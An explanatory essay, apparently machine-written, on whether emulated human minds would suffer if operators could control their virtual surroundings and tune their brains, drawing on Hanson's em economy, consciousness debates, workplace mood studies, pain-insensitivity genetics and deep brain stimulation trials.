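# Would Emulated Minds Suffer Much If Their Experiences and Brains Could Be Controlled?

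## What is an emulated mind, and what could others control about it?

An emulated mind, or em, is a computer process that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one yet, but philosophers and economists have been writing about them for more than thirty years, and they disagree about how badly off ems would be.

An em's operator, who could be an employer, an owner, or possibly the em itself, would have unusual control over it. Whoever runs the program could choose everything the em sees, hears and touches, and could also alter its brain. Some writers therefore expect ems to suffer rarely, even if they work long hours for a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker running.

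### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique for making an em. Technicians would first scan a brain. In one version, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls destructive uploading in *Mind Uploading* (2014), they would freeze the brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons lie and how they connect. They would then build a model in which each neuron has a software counterpart that responds to incoming signals as the original did. Finally, a computer would run the model, connected to artificial or virtual eyes, ears and limbs.

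Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared it to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as they know the language it was written in. So people might own working ems for years without knowing much about how to improve them.

An emulation copies the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour, unlike a program that only imitates the person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but it will probably make something up when asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

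In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the largest wiring map to date, which covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and they describe modelling it as out of reach. The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A model also needs more than a wiring map. When hobbyists connected the fly map to video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, pointed out that the map gives the number of connections between neurons but lacks their exact strength and delay and the electrical properties of each cell. Neuroscientists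 also disagree about how much detail a scan must capture. Of the 312 who answered a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, 70.5% thought that long-term memories are held mainly in wiring and connection strengths, but they did not agree on which specific features matter. Scientists cited in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, expect emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades.

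Current brain models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for example) that adjusts how whole circuits behave. This omission matters for suffering because neuromodulation strongly affects mood. Hanson expected in 1994 that the first brain models that were not quite good enough would get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, and that most of them would go mad or attempt suicide. The argument that ems would rarely suffer is about ems that work properly. Failed prototypes are a separate concern, and pleasant surroundings might not help them.

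### Hanson's economy of copies

Most discussion of how ems would live starts from Hanson, who first described his scenario in the 1994 essay and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He was still presenting it in 2023. The scenario is driven mainly by how cheap it would be to copy ems.

Suppose someone offers to pay to copy an emulated contract lawyer. She may well agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy can start work at once, without a childhood or law school, and if wages are high enough, it can even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes the wage down, and copying stays profitable until the wage falls to the least that any such lawyer will accept. A few willing lawyers are enough to push the wage that low, since each can supply as many workers as the market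 will take. Hanson argues that the result is more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and that many of the original lawyers lose their jobs.

The same process would happen in other trades. In the book, Hanson estimates that by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages will have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original person. (The essay had suggested that the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning was expensive or the earliest ems ran very fast.) A population of billions would then have the temperaments of very few people. If an operator found conditions that suited one em, they would suit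 its whole clan, and a mistake would also affect the whole clan.

Typical ems in this world are mentally fifty or older and work perhaps twelve hours a day. Short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs do much of the work. They begin at the start of a working day and retire or end by its close. Hanson says ems this poor need not go hungry or be in pain.

An em's speed depends on its hardware. The typical worker in *The Age of Em* is a "kilo-em", which runs at a thousand times human speed. A kilo-em would finish a shift of twelve subjective hours, meaning hours as the em experiences them, in 43 seconds of clock time, and would experience about two years and nine months in one calendar day. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so an hour of experience costs about the same whether the em is fast or slow. Welfare should be measured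 in subjective time, so a kilo-em left in distress for an hour of clock time should be counted as suffering for about six weeks.

Hanson's scenario depends on some large assumptions. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and he expected other kinds of artificial intelligence to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That forecast looks poor in 2026, because ordinary AI systems already do skilled work and human emulation is still decades off. If the forecast is wrong, ems might be few, or might exist for reasons other than cheap labour, so there may never be vast numbers of them on subsistence pay. The question of whether a controlled mind would suffer would still be relevant.

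### Surroundings and brains

An operator can affect how an em feels in two ways. Environment control means choosing what the em perceives, including its virtual body, while leaving its brain unaltered. Brain tuning means changing the emulated brain so that the em feels, wants or reacts differently.

After ten hours at a desk, a human body would be sending signals of a sore back. If an em spent ten hours at a virtual desk, an operator using environment control would leave those signals out, so the em's unchanged brain would have no backache to respond to. With brain tuning, the signals could arrive as usual, but the operator would have altered the brain so that they no longer bothered the em, much as some drugs might.

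Controlling an em's environment and tuning its brain require different kinds of knowledge. An em needs eyes and ears of some sort, so anyone who can run one must already know how to feed it signals, and this gives them a good deal of control over its environment. Tuning requires knowing what to change inside the brain, which its makers don't need to know to port it. Hanson accordingly assumes that nobody in the em era can usefully reorganise a brain beyond a "limited set of tweaks". In 1994 he imagined investors using the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, to reshape what uploads value, but he suspected that they would not need to, because human beings vary a great deal and an employer who wants cheerful workaholics can look for some to copy.

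An operator would also have the powers that people have over any software. It could copy an em, with its memories and habits, or pause it for a year without the em experiencing any of that time. It could also restore an earlier state. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an operator could remove a bad afternoon from an em's memory, though the em would still have lived through it. An operator could also delete an em. Hanson thinks ems would come to see the deletion of a spur less as death than as choosing not to remember a part of themselves.

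Copying and restoring would let an operator tune an em by experiment. The operator could save the em, try a change, record the result, then reload the saved em and try another change on the same mind, which no doctor can do with a patient. A cruel operator could use this method as well as a kind one. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who expects most ems to be slaves in effect, imagines owners giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to see what they can achieve, and then holding every other copy to that standard under threat of pain.

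Much therefore depends on who operates the em. In Hanson's book, ems often manage their own speed and connections, and many can veto new copies. They also fear mind theft, which would give a stranger all of these controls.

### The argument in premises

Suffering here means an unpleasant experience that the subject minds having, although philosophers dispute whether minding is essential. The argument that ems would suffer little depends on control over their experiences, control over their brains, and a claim about motives.

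1. An em's suffering has its causes in its surroundings, in its brain, or in both. For a mind that runs on a computer this is close to a truism, but what an operator would have to change depends on what suffering is. Can a mind suffer without caring that it suffers?
2. Operators can set the surroundings. How much suffering would that remove?
3. Operators can set the brain. How far could they tune it to suffer less?
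4. Those who hold the controls have reason to prevent suffering, or at least no reason to cause it. Would contented or distressed workers be more profitable?
5. So suffering among ems would be rare.

The argument requires changes that relieve an em's distress without making it a worse worker. Otherwise, each premise could be true on its own and the argument would still fail, because an operator would have the power to prevent suffering but, at subsistence wages, a strong reason not to use it.

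Even if suffering were rare, the total could be enormous with billions of fast minds running, so it matters how much suffering a few badly treated ems could add. Well-meaning operators could also fail to prevent suffering if they could not tell whether a tuned mind was suffering. And an em might never suffer but still have a poor life. This is the worry about engineered contentment, which is satisfaction that comes from selecting or altering a mind rather than from improving its circumstances.

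### Whether ems would be conscious

All of this assumes that an em has experiences. We cannot tell from its behaviour whether it does, because a good emulation would act as if it felt things either way.

Chalmers thinks an em would be conscious. He describes a case in which tiny devices replace a person's neurons one at a time, each sending exactly the signals the old neuron would have sent. (He assumes that a computer can reproduce what a neuron does.) The person keeps behaving normally and saying that they are conscious. If consciousness disappeared during the process, it would either vanish all at once when a single neuron was replaced, or fade, so that for a time the person had badly degraded experience but sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would remain to the end. He also thinks the finished em would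 have the same sorts of experience as the original brain.

Caplan writes that an em would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". In another Econlib post (2016), he starts from the problem of other minds, which is that each of us observes only our own thoughts and feelings and has to infer everyone else's. Many things, such as diaries and films, express feelings without having any, so he concludes that acting like a conscious being is poor evidence of being one. In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traces the denial that ems feel pain to an intuition that nothing could be both mind and matter. Caplan replies in *A Philosophical Bet*, on Bet On It, that nobody can see pain through a microscope, so finding only physical parts in a head does not show that pain is physical.

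The diary is a weak comparison for an em because it preserves some of what a mind produced, while an emulation would reproduce the processes that produced it. The point about the microscope is harder to answer, but it applies equally to living brains. Chalmers similarly observes that nobody can explain how neurons give rise to experience either. His argument is therefore the stronger of the two, but it is well short of proof, and philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological will reject it.

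If Caplan is right, ems do not suffer however anyone treats them, so we will assume he is wrong and that ems are conscious. We will also assume that an em whose brain nobody has tuned feels what its original would have felt in the same situation. Without this second assumption, we could not use what doctors and psychologists know about human pain and mood to predict an em's.

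## How much suffering would control of the surroundings remove?

Hanson thinks that ems could be poor without the physical hardships that usually come with poverty. He writes in *The Age of Em*, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, that poor ems "need not suffer" hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. He made a stronger claim in January 2015, in the *Superintelligence 18* session of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that ems might have to work many hours to survive but would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness "unless they wanted them".

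That remark assumes that ems get to choose, whereas the owners Caplan describes would use the same hardships as threats. For now, suppose the operator means well but controls only the environment.

### Why comfort would be cheap

According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the main costs of running an em are computing hardware and memory. A virtual room would add little to these costs. Video games already keep people absorbed for hours with far less computing power than a brain emulation would need, and the operator only has to simulate the room that the em is in. A filthy hut takes about as much computing as a clean bedroom, so the operator wouldn't save money by making the room unpleasant. If the scenery cost a thousandth as much as the brain, an em that earned just enough to run its brain would need to earn 0.1% more to live somewhere pleasant.

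Simulating a place so well that an em could not tell it from a physical one, even by examining it closely, might take many times the computing power of the em's own brain. Poor ems might be unable to afford this, and live instead in mansions where the coffee tastes slightly wrong. That could be unpleasant for someone with fifty years of memories of real coffee, but much less unpleasant than hunger.

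"Poor" is a slightly odd word for people who live like this. A Bayesian Investor blog review of Hanson's book suggests that we could just as well call them rich people with high living expenses.

Some members of the reading group doubted that comfort would do much for ems. One replied that its benefit is limited, because removing hunger and cold helps by a fixed amount and luxurious surroundings can give only so much pleasure. Another objected that luxury distracts, so ems who cared about their surroundings would lose work to ems who ignored them and, in a competitive enough economy, would die out. Hanson answered that the surroundings would have to be "not overly distracting" but could still be luxurious. In the book, ems spend their leisure in places of spectacular comfort and beauty and do most of their work in virtual offices that avoid distracting them.

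I̶n̶ ̶t̶h̶i̶s̶

 exchange Hanson has the better argument, at least about suffering. Competition might cost the office its sea view, but a sore back is itself a distraction, so an employer who wanted concentration would leave it out. The ceiling is the more serious objection. Once the operator has removed pain and dirt, even better scenery may not make up for whatever else is wrong with the em's life.

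### Which miseries come from outside the brain?

Injury would disappear almost completely. Hanson expects virtual worlds to prevent direct violence, and a virtual hand on a virtual stove need not send any signal of heat. But the operator would have to send the signals of a healthy body, not just cut signals off. Many people who lose an arm or a leg still feel pain in the missing limb, so an em with no body at all might feel pain too.

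Hunger would disappear in the same way, as long as the operator also controlled the hormones and other chemical signals that a body sends to its brain. So would infections, arthritis and most other illness. Control of the surroundings would not remove disorders of the brain itself. If the original person was prone to depression, a faithful copy would be too, however pleasant its surroundings. Hanson expects the most copied people to be unusually free of neuroticism, but that would result from how they were selected, not from where they lived.

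Controlling the surroundings would remove only some fatigue. Virtual muscles need never ache, but sleepiness builds up in the brain the longer a person stays awake, and concentration fades after hours of hard thinking even in comfortable surroundings. An accurate emulation would reproduce both. Boredom also depends on how a person's brain responds to a task. Hanson argues that automation would leave most ems with work that is at least modestly challenging, which should help, but pleasant surroundings would not make dull work interesting. They would not shorten the working hours either, because the em has to earn its running costs.

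Companionship could be the most expensive comfort. Hanson thought filling virtual worlds with intelligent non-em characters would usually cost too much, and a companion who is an em costs as much to run as the worker. His estimate looks dated now that ordinary AI systems can hold a conversation cheaply, but these systems may be poor substitutes for old friends. Ems would at least have colleagues. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together, and these teams would almost never break up in the larger labour markets.

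The people an em left behind would be harder to replace. If a kilo-em asked its human wife a question and she took ten seconds to answer, it would wait two hours and 47 minutes. A newly scanned em could therefore, in effect, lose its family while they were still alive. Backups should make sudden death rare, and teams that end together leave few colleagues to grieve, but the em would still remember the people it missed.

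An em's fear of being ended comes from what it knows about its future. Hanson expects short-lived copies to accept being ended. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* doubts this, because each copy would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. If Hanson is right, the copies' attitudes protect them from this fear, and their surroundings matter little.

The operator could try to remove some of these miseries by lying. It could forge messages from the wife, or tell a copy due to end at six o'clock that it had years to live. Such lies would be difficult in Hanson's scenario, where ems can usually verify whom they are dealing with and insist on reliable records of their copying. Lying would be easier if the operator controlled all of an em's sources of information, but even then the operator could not hide facts the em needed for its job.

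### Does poverty hurt less when everyone is poor?

Pleasant surroundings might not relieve the pain of low status, but Hanson argues separately that since most ems would be poor, their poverty would not cause the pain of low status that it does in a society where most people are rich.

Some research on income supports him. People judge their own situation partly by comparing it with other people's, which *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) lists as a well-documented departure from standard economic theory. *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) reports that survey evidence is largely inconsistent with most people's belief that they would be happier if they were richer.

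But people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living, as Max Roser finds in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), which compares answers from the Gallup World Poll with average national income. If comparison with neighbours were all that mattered, people in countries where nearly everyone is poor would be about as satisfied as people in rich ones.

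This evidence weakens Hanson's argument less than it might seem to. People in poor countries often lack food, medicine and decent housing, and a virtual world would supply ems with the equivalent of all three. People in poor countries can also see how the rich live elsewhere. And the poll asked about living standards, which people can dislike without being miserable from hour to hour. But it does show that deprivation matters as well as rank, so Hanson's argument would work only if ems were free of deprivation.

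Ems would still be short of time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that philosophybear quotes, says that if people were not poor, we would not see them working sixty-hour weeks in jobs where they have to smile while their bosses abuse them. An em that worked Hanson's twelve-hour day five days a week would work sixty hours, so by Yudkowsky's test it could be poor even in luxurious surroundings.

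Ems would not all be equal in rank either. Hanson expects wages to be more equal than ours but speeds to be much less equal. He expects faster ems to have higher status and speed to divide society into classes. He also compares typical ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists in how elite they are. People like that may be used to winning. A copy who remembered being the best lawyer in the city and now had a million equals might feel the loss even if nobody around her was richer.

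### How people feel while they work

Work would fill most of an em's waking life, so its mood at work matters more than its mood during leisure. Researchers have measured people's moods at work in two main ways. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which Kahneman and colleagues introduced in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004), people review the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt. In experience sampling, a device prompts people at random moments to report how they feel right then.

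The 2004 study covered 909 employed women in Texas. Of all their activities, working ranked second lowest for positive feelings, above only commuting, and highest for negative ones such as frustration, worry and feeling hassled. Time with the boss was particularly bad, much worse than time with other colleagues. Poor sleep and time pressure affected the women's moods more than wealth did, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Kahneman, Krueger develop happiness survey* (2005).

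A much larger study used experience sampling. Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, analysed about 1.3 million responses from 20,946 British workers, whose phones prompted them at random times to rate their happiness and relaxation from 0 to 100. Comparing each person with themselves at other times, they found these averages:

| | Not working | Working | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
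| Happiness | 69.0 | 60.8 | −8.2 |
| Relaxation | 67.6 | 55.2 | −12.4 |

Of the 40 activities on the list, only being sick in bed was associated with lower happiness than paid work. An em would never be sick in bed or commute, so work could well be the worst part of its day.

We can also use the figures to estimate how longer working hours might affect happiness. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours and works for eight of them would have an average happiness of 64.9. With twelve hours of work, the average would fall to 62.9, and a short-lived copy that did nothing but work would average 60.8. The differences are small, and none of the averages looks like misery. However, the calculation assumes that the twelfth hour of work feels no worse than the first, which is doubtful if fatigue builds up.

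An average can also hide bad hours. A worker could average 61 by being mildly content all day, or by being happy in the morning and wretched in the afternoon. Kahneman and Krueger therefore proposed measuring the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state, which is closer to what we want to know about ems.

Ems could feel better or worse than these workers. Bryson and MacKerron's volunteers were younger and richer than most British people and probably had better jobs, so ordinary work may feel worse than theirs did. But ems would mostly be copies of people who liked working. Momentary feelings also leave out some of what people value in a job. Bryson and MacKerron note that work contributes a good deal to people's satisfaction with their lives, and that losing a job sharply lowers their well-being, usually until they find another.

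Controlling an em's surroundings could improve some of the conditions that made work unpleasant in these studies. An operator could eliminate the commute, give the em a silent bedroom and let it work from a virtual home. But the operator could not remove deadlines or the boss without changing the job.

### One working day

Suppose a kilo-em copied from the contract lawyer wakes at 7 a.m. and works from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Her operator wants her to be comfortable but will not alter her brain. The times in the table are subjective.

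| Time | Bad moment | Could a change in what she perceives remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | She wakes with a stiff neck. | Yes. Her virtual body need not send the signal. |
| 7:20 | She writes to her human brother. He answers within a minute, but she gets his reply at midnight. | No. The delay comes from the difference in their speeds. |
| 7:40 | She faces a crowded train to work. | Yes. She can step straight into her office. |
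| 11:00 | Her ninth lease of the morning bores her. | Hardly. A nicer office leaves her with the same lease. |
| 13:00 | She is hungry. | Yes. She can still eat for pleasure. |
| 15:00 | Her manager criticises her for missing a clause. | Partly. Software could soften his voice, but she needs to hear about the clause. |
| 18:00 | Her eyes ache and she can't concentrate. | The ache, yes. The poor concentration arises in her brain. |
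| 20:30 | She learns that the firm is making 500 copies of a colleague and none of her. | Only by hiding the news. |
| 22:30 | She lies awake wondering whether she will have work next month. | Only by deceiving her about her prospects. |

The operator can remove an emulated worker's stiff neck, train commute, hunger and aching eyes at almost no cost. Most of the suffering that remains is the ordinary unhappiness of an office worker with long hours and an insecure job. It is much milder than the suffering of a starving or injured person, but many people who work in comfortable offices already feel it.

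Her operator could deal with the evening fatigue without altering her brain or lying to her. The operator could save her state at nine in the morning, when she is fresh, and start a spur from it for each of the afternoon's tasks. Hanson expects many such tasks to take about an hour, which is too short for a spur to get tired. But this would spare her suffering only if each spur really did not mind ending or retiring after its hour.

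## How far could an emulated brain be tuned to suffer less?

Even in comfortable surroundings, the emulated lawyer was bored by her ninth lease, unable to concentrate by evening, and awake at half past ten worrying about work. These states arise in her brain, so an operator would have to alter it to relieve them without lying to her or cutting her life short. No theory of the brain is good enough to predict which changes would help, but the operator might find some by trial and error.

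### Copy, test, restore

Suppose the operator wants her to worry less at night. The search for a suitable change could go like this:

1. Save her state at ten o'clock on an ordinary evening.
2. Start two copies from it and leave the first alone. In the second, change one setting, such as how strongly the cells in one small region respond to serotonin, a chemical that affects mood.
3. Run both copies through the night and the next working day. Record how long each lies awake, how she says she feels, and how many mistakes she makes in a lease.
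4. If the altered copy feels worse or works worse, drop the change and return to the saved state. If she feels better and works as well, repeat the test from other evenings and for longer.
5. Keep a change that passes, and begin again with another setting.

An unaltered copy is a much better comparison than another person. Patients in a drug trial differ in their genes, histories and luck, so researchers may need hundreds of them to detect a modest effect. Two copies of the lawyer would share all of these until the test began. If the operator also gave them the same inputs and the same random numbers, they would have identical nights unless the change made a difference. Small differences could still grow (one copy might happen to remember a quarrel with her brother), so the operator would have to average over many nights.

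The tests would also be quick. Antidepressant trials typically last six to eight weeks, and a kilo-em lives through eight weeks in 81 minutes. It lives through ten years in under four days, so many slow harms would have time to appear. The hardware would still cost money. A trial with 200 copies for eight weeks each would use about 31 years of running time, or 16 minutes per worker if a million workers then received the change.

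In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander expects many changes to emulated brains to resemble psychiatric drugs, and some to simulate what those drugs do in a living brain. A swallowed drug reaches the whole body, but an operator could apply its effect to one small region of an emulated brain, with no liver or heart to harm. Alexander adds that research on living brains is slow because it is hard to open a brain without killing the person, and because governments restrict such experiments. Researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of an emulated brain and reload any that died.

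A commenter on Overcoming Bias calls such tuning "software Prozac" and compares it to neurosurgery with atom-scale precision, an instant undo and an identical control brain. The commenter guesses that surgeons with those advantages could redesign a person's motivation within weeks. That seems optimistic because, even with an instant undo, an operator would need time to learn what a change does. A change that cheers someone up for an afternoon may wear off or cause trouble a year later.

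Ems might run these trials on themselves. Cold Takes' *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different ways of gaining a skill, then keep the most successful version. A footnote describes a scenario in which New Yorkers are paid to make copies that move to Chicago, and any copy that regrets the move can replace itself with another copy of the New York version. The lawyer could likewise let a calmer copy decide whether to stay calm. But changing the brain, unlike moving to Chicago, might alter the copy's judgement so much that it would approve of almost anything, including the change.

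A copy that panicked for a week during a test would still have lived through that week, even after the operator restored the saved state. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the researcher Anders Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated mind may volunteer for very painful or lethal experiments, knowing that a backup will replace the suffering copy. Current rules on self-experimentation would forbid it. Researchers could reduce the harm by stopping a trial at the first sign of distress, or by starting with emulated animals. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg proposes virtual painkillers for such animals.

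### How much could anyone change without understanding the brain?

Hanson's "limited set of tweaks" could still include substantial ones. According to the Bayesian Investor review of his book, he allows for fairly quick improvements that would at most double an em's IQ before returns diminish.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, is more optimistic about experimenting. He imagines altering the emulation software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or different genes. He also thinks most of these changes would leave the em cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. The experimenters would need only a few successes, because they could copy those and delete the failures.

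In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that a mind's values may not be easy to separate from its other parts. He adds that genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting people to work in loyal teams. Making a mind even more loyal would probably make it worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly.

This argument is good for loyalty, and probably for intelligence too, since evolution selected for both. It is weaker for suffering, because evolution did not select for comfort for its own sake. The level of worry that helped our ancestors survive predators may be far higher than an emulated lawyer who has backups needs. Large reductions in distress could therefore be possible even if large gains in intelligence are not.

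Some critics of Hanson point to the brain's resilience. Children can grow up to lead fairly normal lives after surgeons remove or disconnect half the brain to stop severe epilepsy. This supports the view that a brain can survive large changes, but it gives little reason to think an arbitrary change would improve one.

An operator could search for ways to reduce suffering by trial and error if there were few enough changes to try. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson lists signal-processing models for all the kinds of brain cells among the requirements for emulation. Anyone with those models could adjust their settings without knowing how the cells together produce a thought. Humans have 14 known kinds of serotonin receptor, and one widely used map divides the cortex into 360 areas. Turning each kind of receptor up or down in each area gives at most 10,080 changes,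 few enough to test one by one. But there are roughly 51 million pairs of such changes, and vastly more combinations of three or four. Trial and error should therefore be much better at finding single adjustments than at finding a new design.

Medicine has already found useful adjustments to the brain without understanding them. In the early 1950s, doctors who gave iproniazid to tuberculosis patients noticed that some grew unusually cheerful, and it became one of the first antidepressants. Researchers still disagree about how antidepressants work. Ems would let them test drug-like changes far faster and more reliably than they can in patients, even if Hanson is right that nobody could reorganise a brain. Even a few dozen of Hanson's 1,000 useful tweaks could be enough to matter if they affected mood.

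### People who feel no pain, and one who feels little fear

The best reason to think such adjustments exist is that some people already live with much less distress than others. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman whom The Independent names as Jo Cameron. Doctors noticed her at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She had also reported no pain from a badly worn hip. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her own flesh, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow".

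She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Habib and colleagues traced this to two genetic variants together. One is a common variant of FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. The other is a rare deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the comparison group's, and about three times as much of two related chemicals.

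Cameron is one person, and her genes are less securely linked to her cheerfulness than to her insensitivity to pain. Her son, who carries the FAAH-OUT deletion without the common variant, is also somewhat insensitive to pain, but less so than she is. Habib and colleagues point to mice with reduced FAAH activity, which show less pain and anxiety, and to people with the common variant, who tend to need less pain relief after surgery. Other genes or a fortunate life may still explain part of Cameron's good mood. But her case shows that someone can reach her late sixties fit, active and married with two children while feeling very little pain or anxiety.

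Reproducing Cameron's condition with a drug has been difficult. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, note that companies had developed many FAAH-blocking drugs over twenty years and that none had reached the clinic. One caused a lethal brain syndrome, which later research attributed to its effects on targets other than FAAH. An operator could avoid that danger by changing only the emulated enzyme, provided the emulation included both the enzyme and anandamide. Cameron has also carried her variants since conception, so the same change might have different effects on a lawyer whose brain developed without them.

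People with mutations that disable a gene called SCN9A feel no pain. The gene encodes a channel in sensory nerve cells. *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* reports that this channel amplifies small changes in voltage until the cell fires. Without a working channel, an injury does not trigger a pain signal. Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, examined three sisters from a Bedouin family in Israel and a girl in Britain. All four had normal intellectual development and could feel a light touch.

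They had also injured themselves severely. The sisters had burns, broken bones and bone infections, and had bitten off the tips of their tongues. The British girl broke a bone in her foot at four, and because she showed no pain, doctors took the redness for a skin infection and didn't X-ray the foot for weeks. Such injuries shorten the lives of affected children, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*.

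The British girl also got upset at the sight of blood. Her mutation had removed pain but not her capacity for distress, as one would expect if it acts mainly on nerves outside the brain. The equivalent for an em would be to leave out signals from the virtual body, which an operator could do by controlling only the environment. An operator can therefore learn little from the SCN9A cases about how to tune a brain. Adjustable pain also carries a danger, because a setting that can lower pain can probably also raise it. Other mutations in SCN9A, for example, make the channel too active and cause attacks of severe burning pain.

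By the same reasoning, an em would not need suzetrigine, a painkiller that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain in adults. The drug blocks a related channel in nerves outside the brain. In its main trials, which followed patients after tummy tucks and bunion surgery, it relieved pain better than a placebo but not better than paracetamol combined with the opioid hydrocodone. It is still an important advance for patients, partly because it does not act on the brain as opioids do.

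### Stimulating the brain to treat depression

Deep brain stimulation is closer to what an operator would do. Surgeons place thin electrodes inside the brain, and a device in the chest sends pulses through them. Doctors can adjust the strength and timing of the pulses. In 2005, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and her colleagues reported that four of six patients with severe depression had recovered or greatly improved after six months of stimulation in the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain.

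The larger BROADEN trial failed to confirm this. Surgeons implanted electrodes in 90 patients whose depression had resisted other treatments. For six months, 60 of them received stimulation and 30 received none, without knowing which group they were in. Twelve of the stimulated patients (20%) improved enough to count as responders, compared with five of the others (17%). The sponsor had stopped recruiting after an interim analysis found that the trial was unlikely to succeed.

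All the patients could have stimulation after the six months, and about half were responders after two years. Perhaps the treatment works slowly, or doctors needed the extra time to find good settings. But there was no comparison group by then, so some patients might have improved without stimulation.

Later studies have had better results, although they were small. In 2016, Isidoor Bergfeld and colleagues in the Netherlands reported on 25 patients with electrodes in a different region, ten of whom responded after a long period of adjustment. Sixteen of the 25 then had the stimulation switched on for some weeks and off for others, without knowing which. Their depression scores averaged 13.6 with it on and 23.1 with it off (higher is worse). In 2023, Mayberg's group reported on ten patients whose electrodes had been positioned using scans of each patient's nerve tracts. After 24 weeks, nine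 had responded and seven were no longer depressed. In a Chinese and British study from late 2025, which used another pair of targets, 13 of 26 patients responded and nine recovered. Neither of the last two studies had a comparison group without stimulation.

So a change at one point in the brain can probably lift some people out of severe depression, but doctors can't reliably choose the right point or settings for a given patient. Copying would help with this. A surgeon chooses one position for an electrode and may spend months adjusting the current, but an operator could test a thousand positions on a thousand copies of an em and apply the best one to the original, without surgery. Still, these patients were very ill, and none of the studies tested whether stimulation can make an ordinary tired person more cheerful.

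### Would a better mood last?

A change that reduces suffering may not work for long. After good or bad events, people tend to drift back towards their usual level of happiness, which psychologists call the hedonic set point. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 22 lottery winners how happy they were on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and a comparison group averaged 3.82, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, which was lower than the other groups but not as low as many people would expect.

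Brickman's study questioned each person only once, so it could not show anyone returning to an earlier level of happiness. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) used a survey that had followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. On average, people who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and only partly recovered, even after finding new work. This suggests that people tend to return to a set point, but that experience can change it.

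An operator could raise an em's mood once, much as good news would. If this raised it by two points on a ten-point scale, and half of the remaining lift faded each month, the em would be one point happier after a month but only 0.03 points happier after six. If the operator instead raised the set point by two points, the em's mood would drift up to the new level and stay there.

Nobody knows exactly what sets a person's baseline mood. Twin studies suggest that genes account for much of the stable difference between people, and Cameron's consistently good mood suggests that the baseline can be very high. But the brain can also counteract a lasting change. People who take opioids for months often need larger doses for the same relief, because their nerve cells become less responsive. If an operator turned up one kind of receptor in an emulated brain, others might adjust to cancel the effect.

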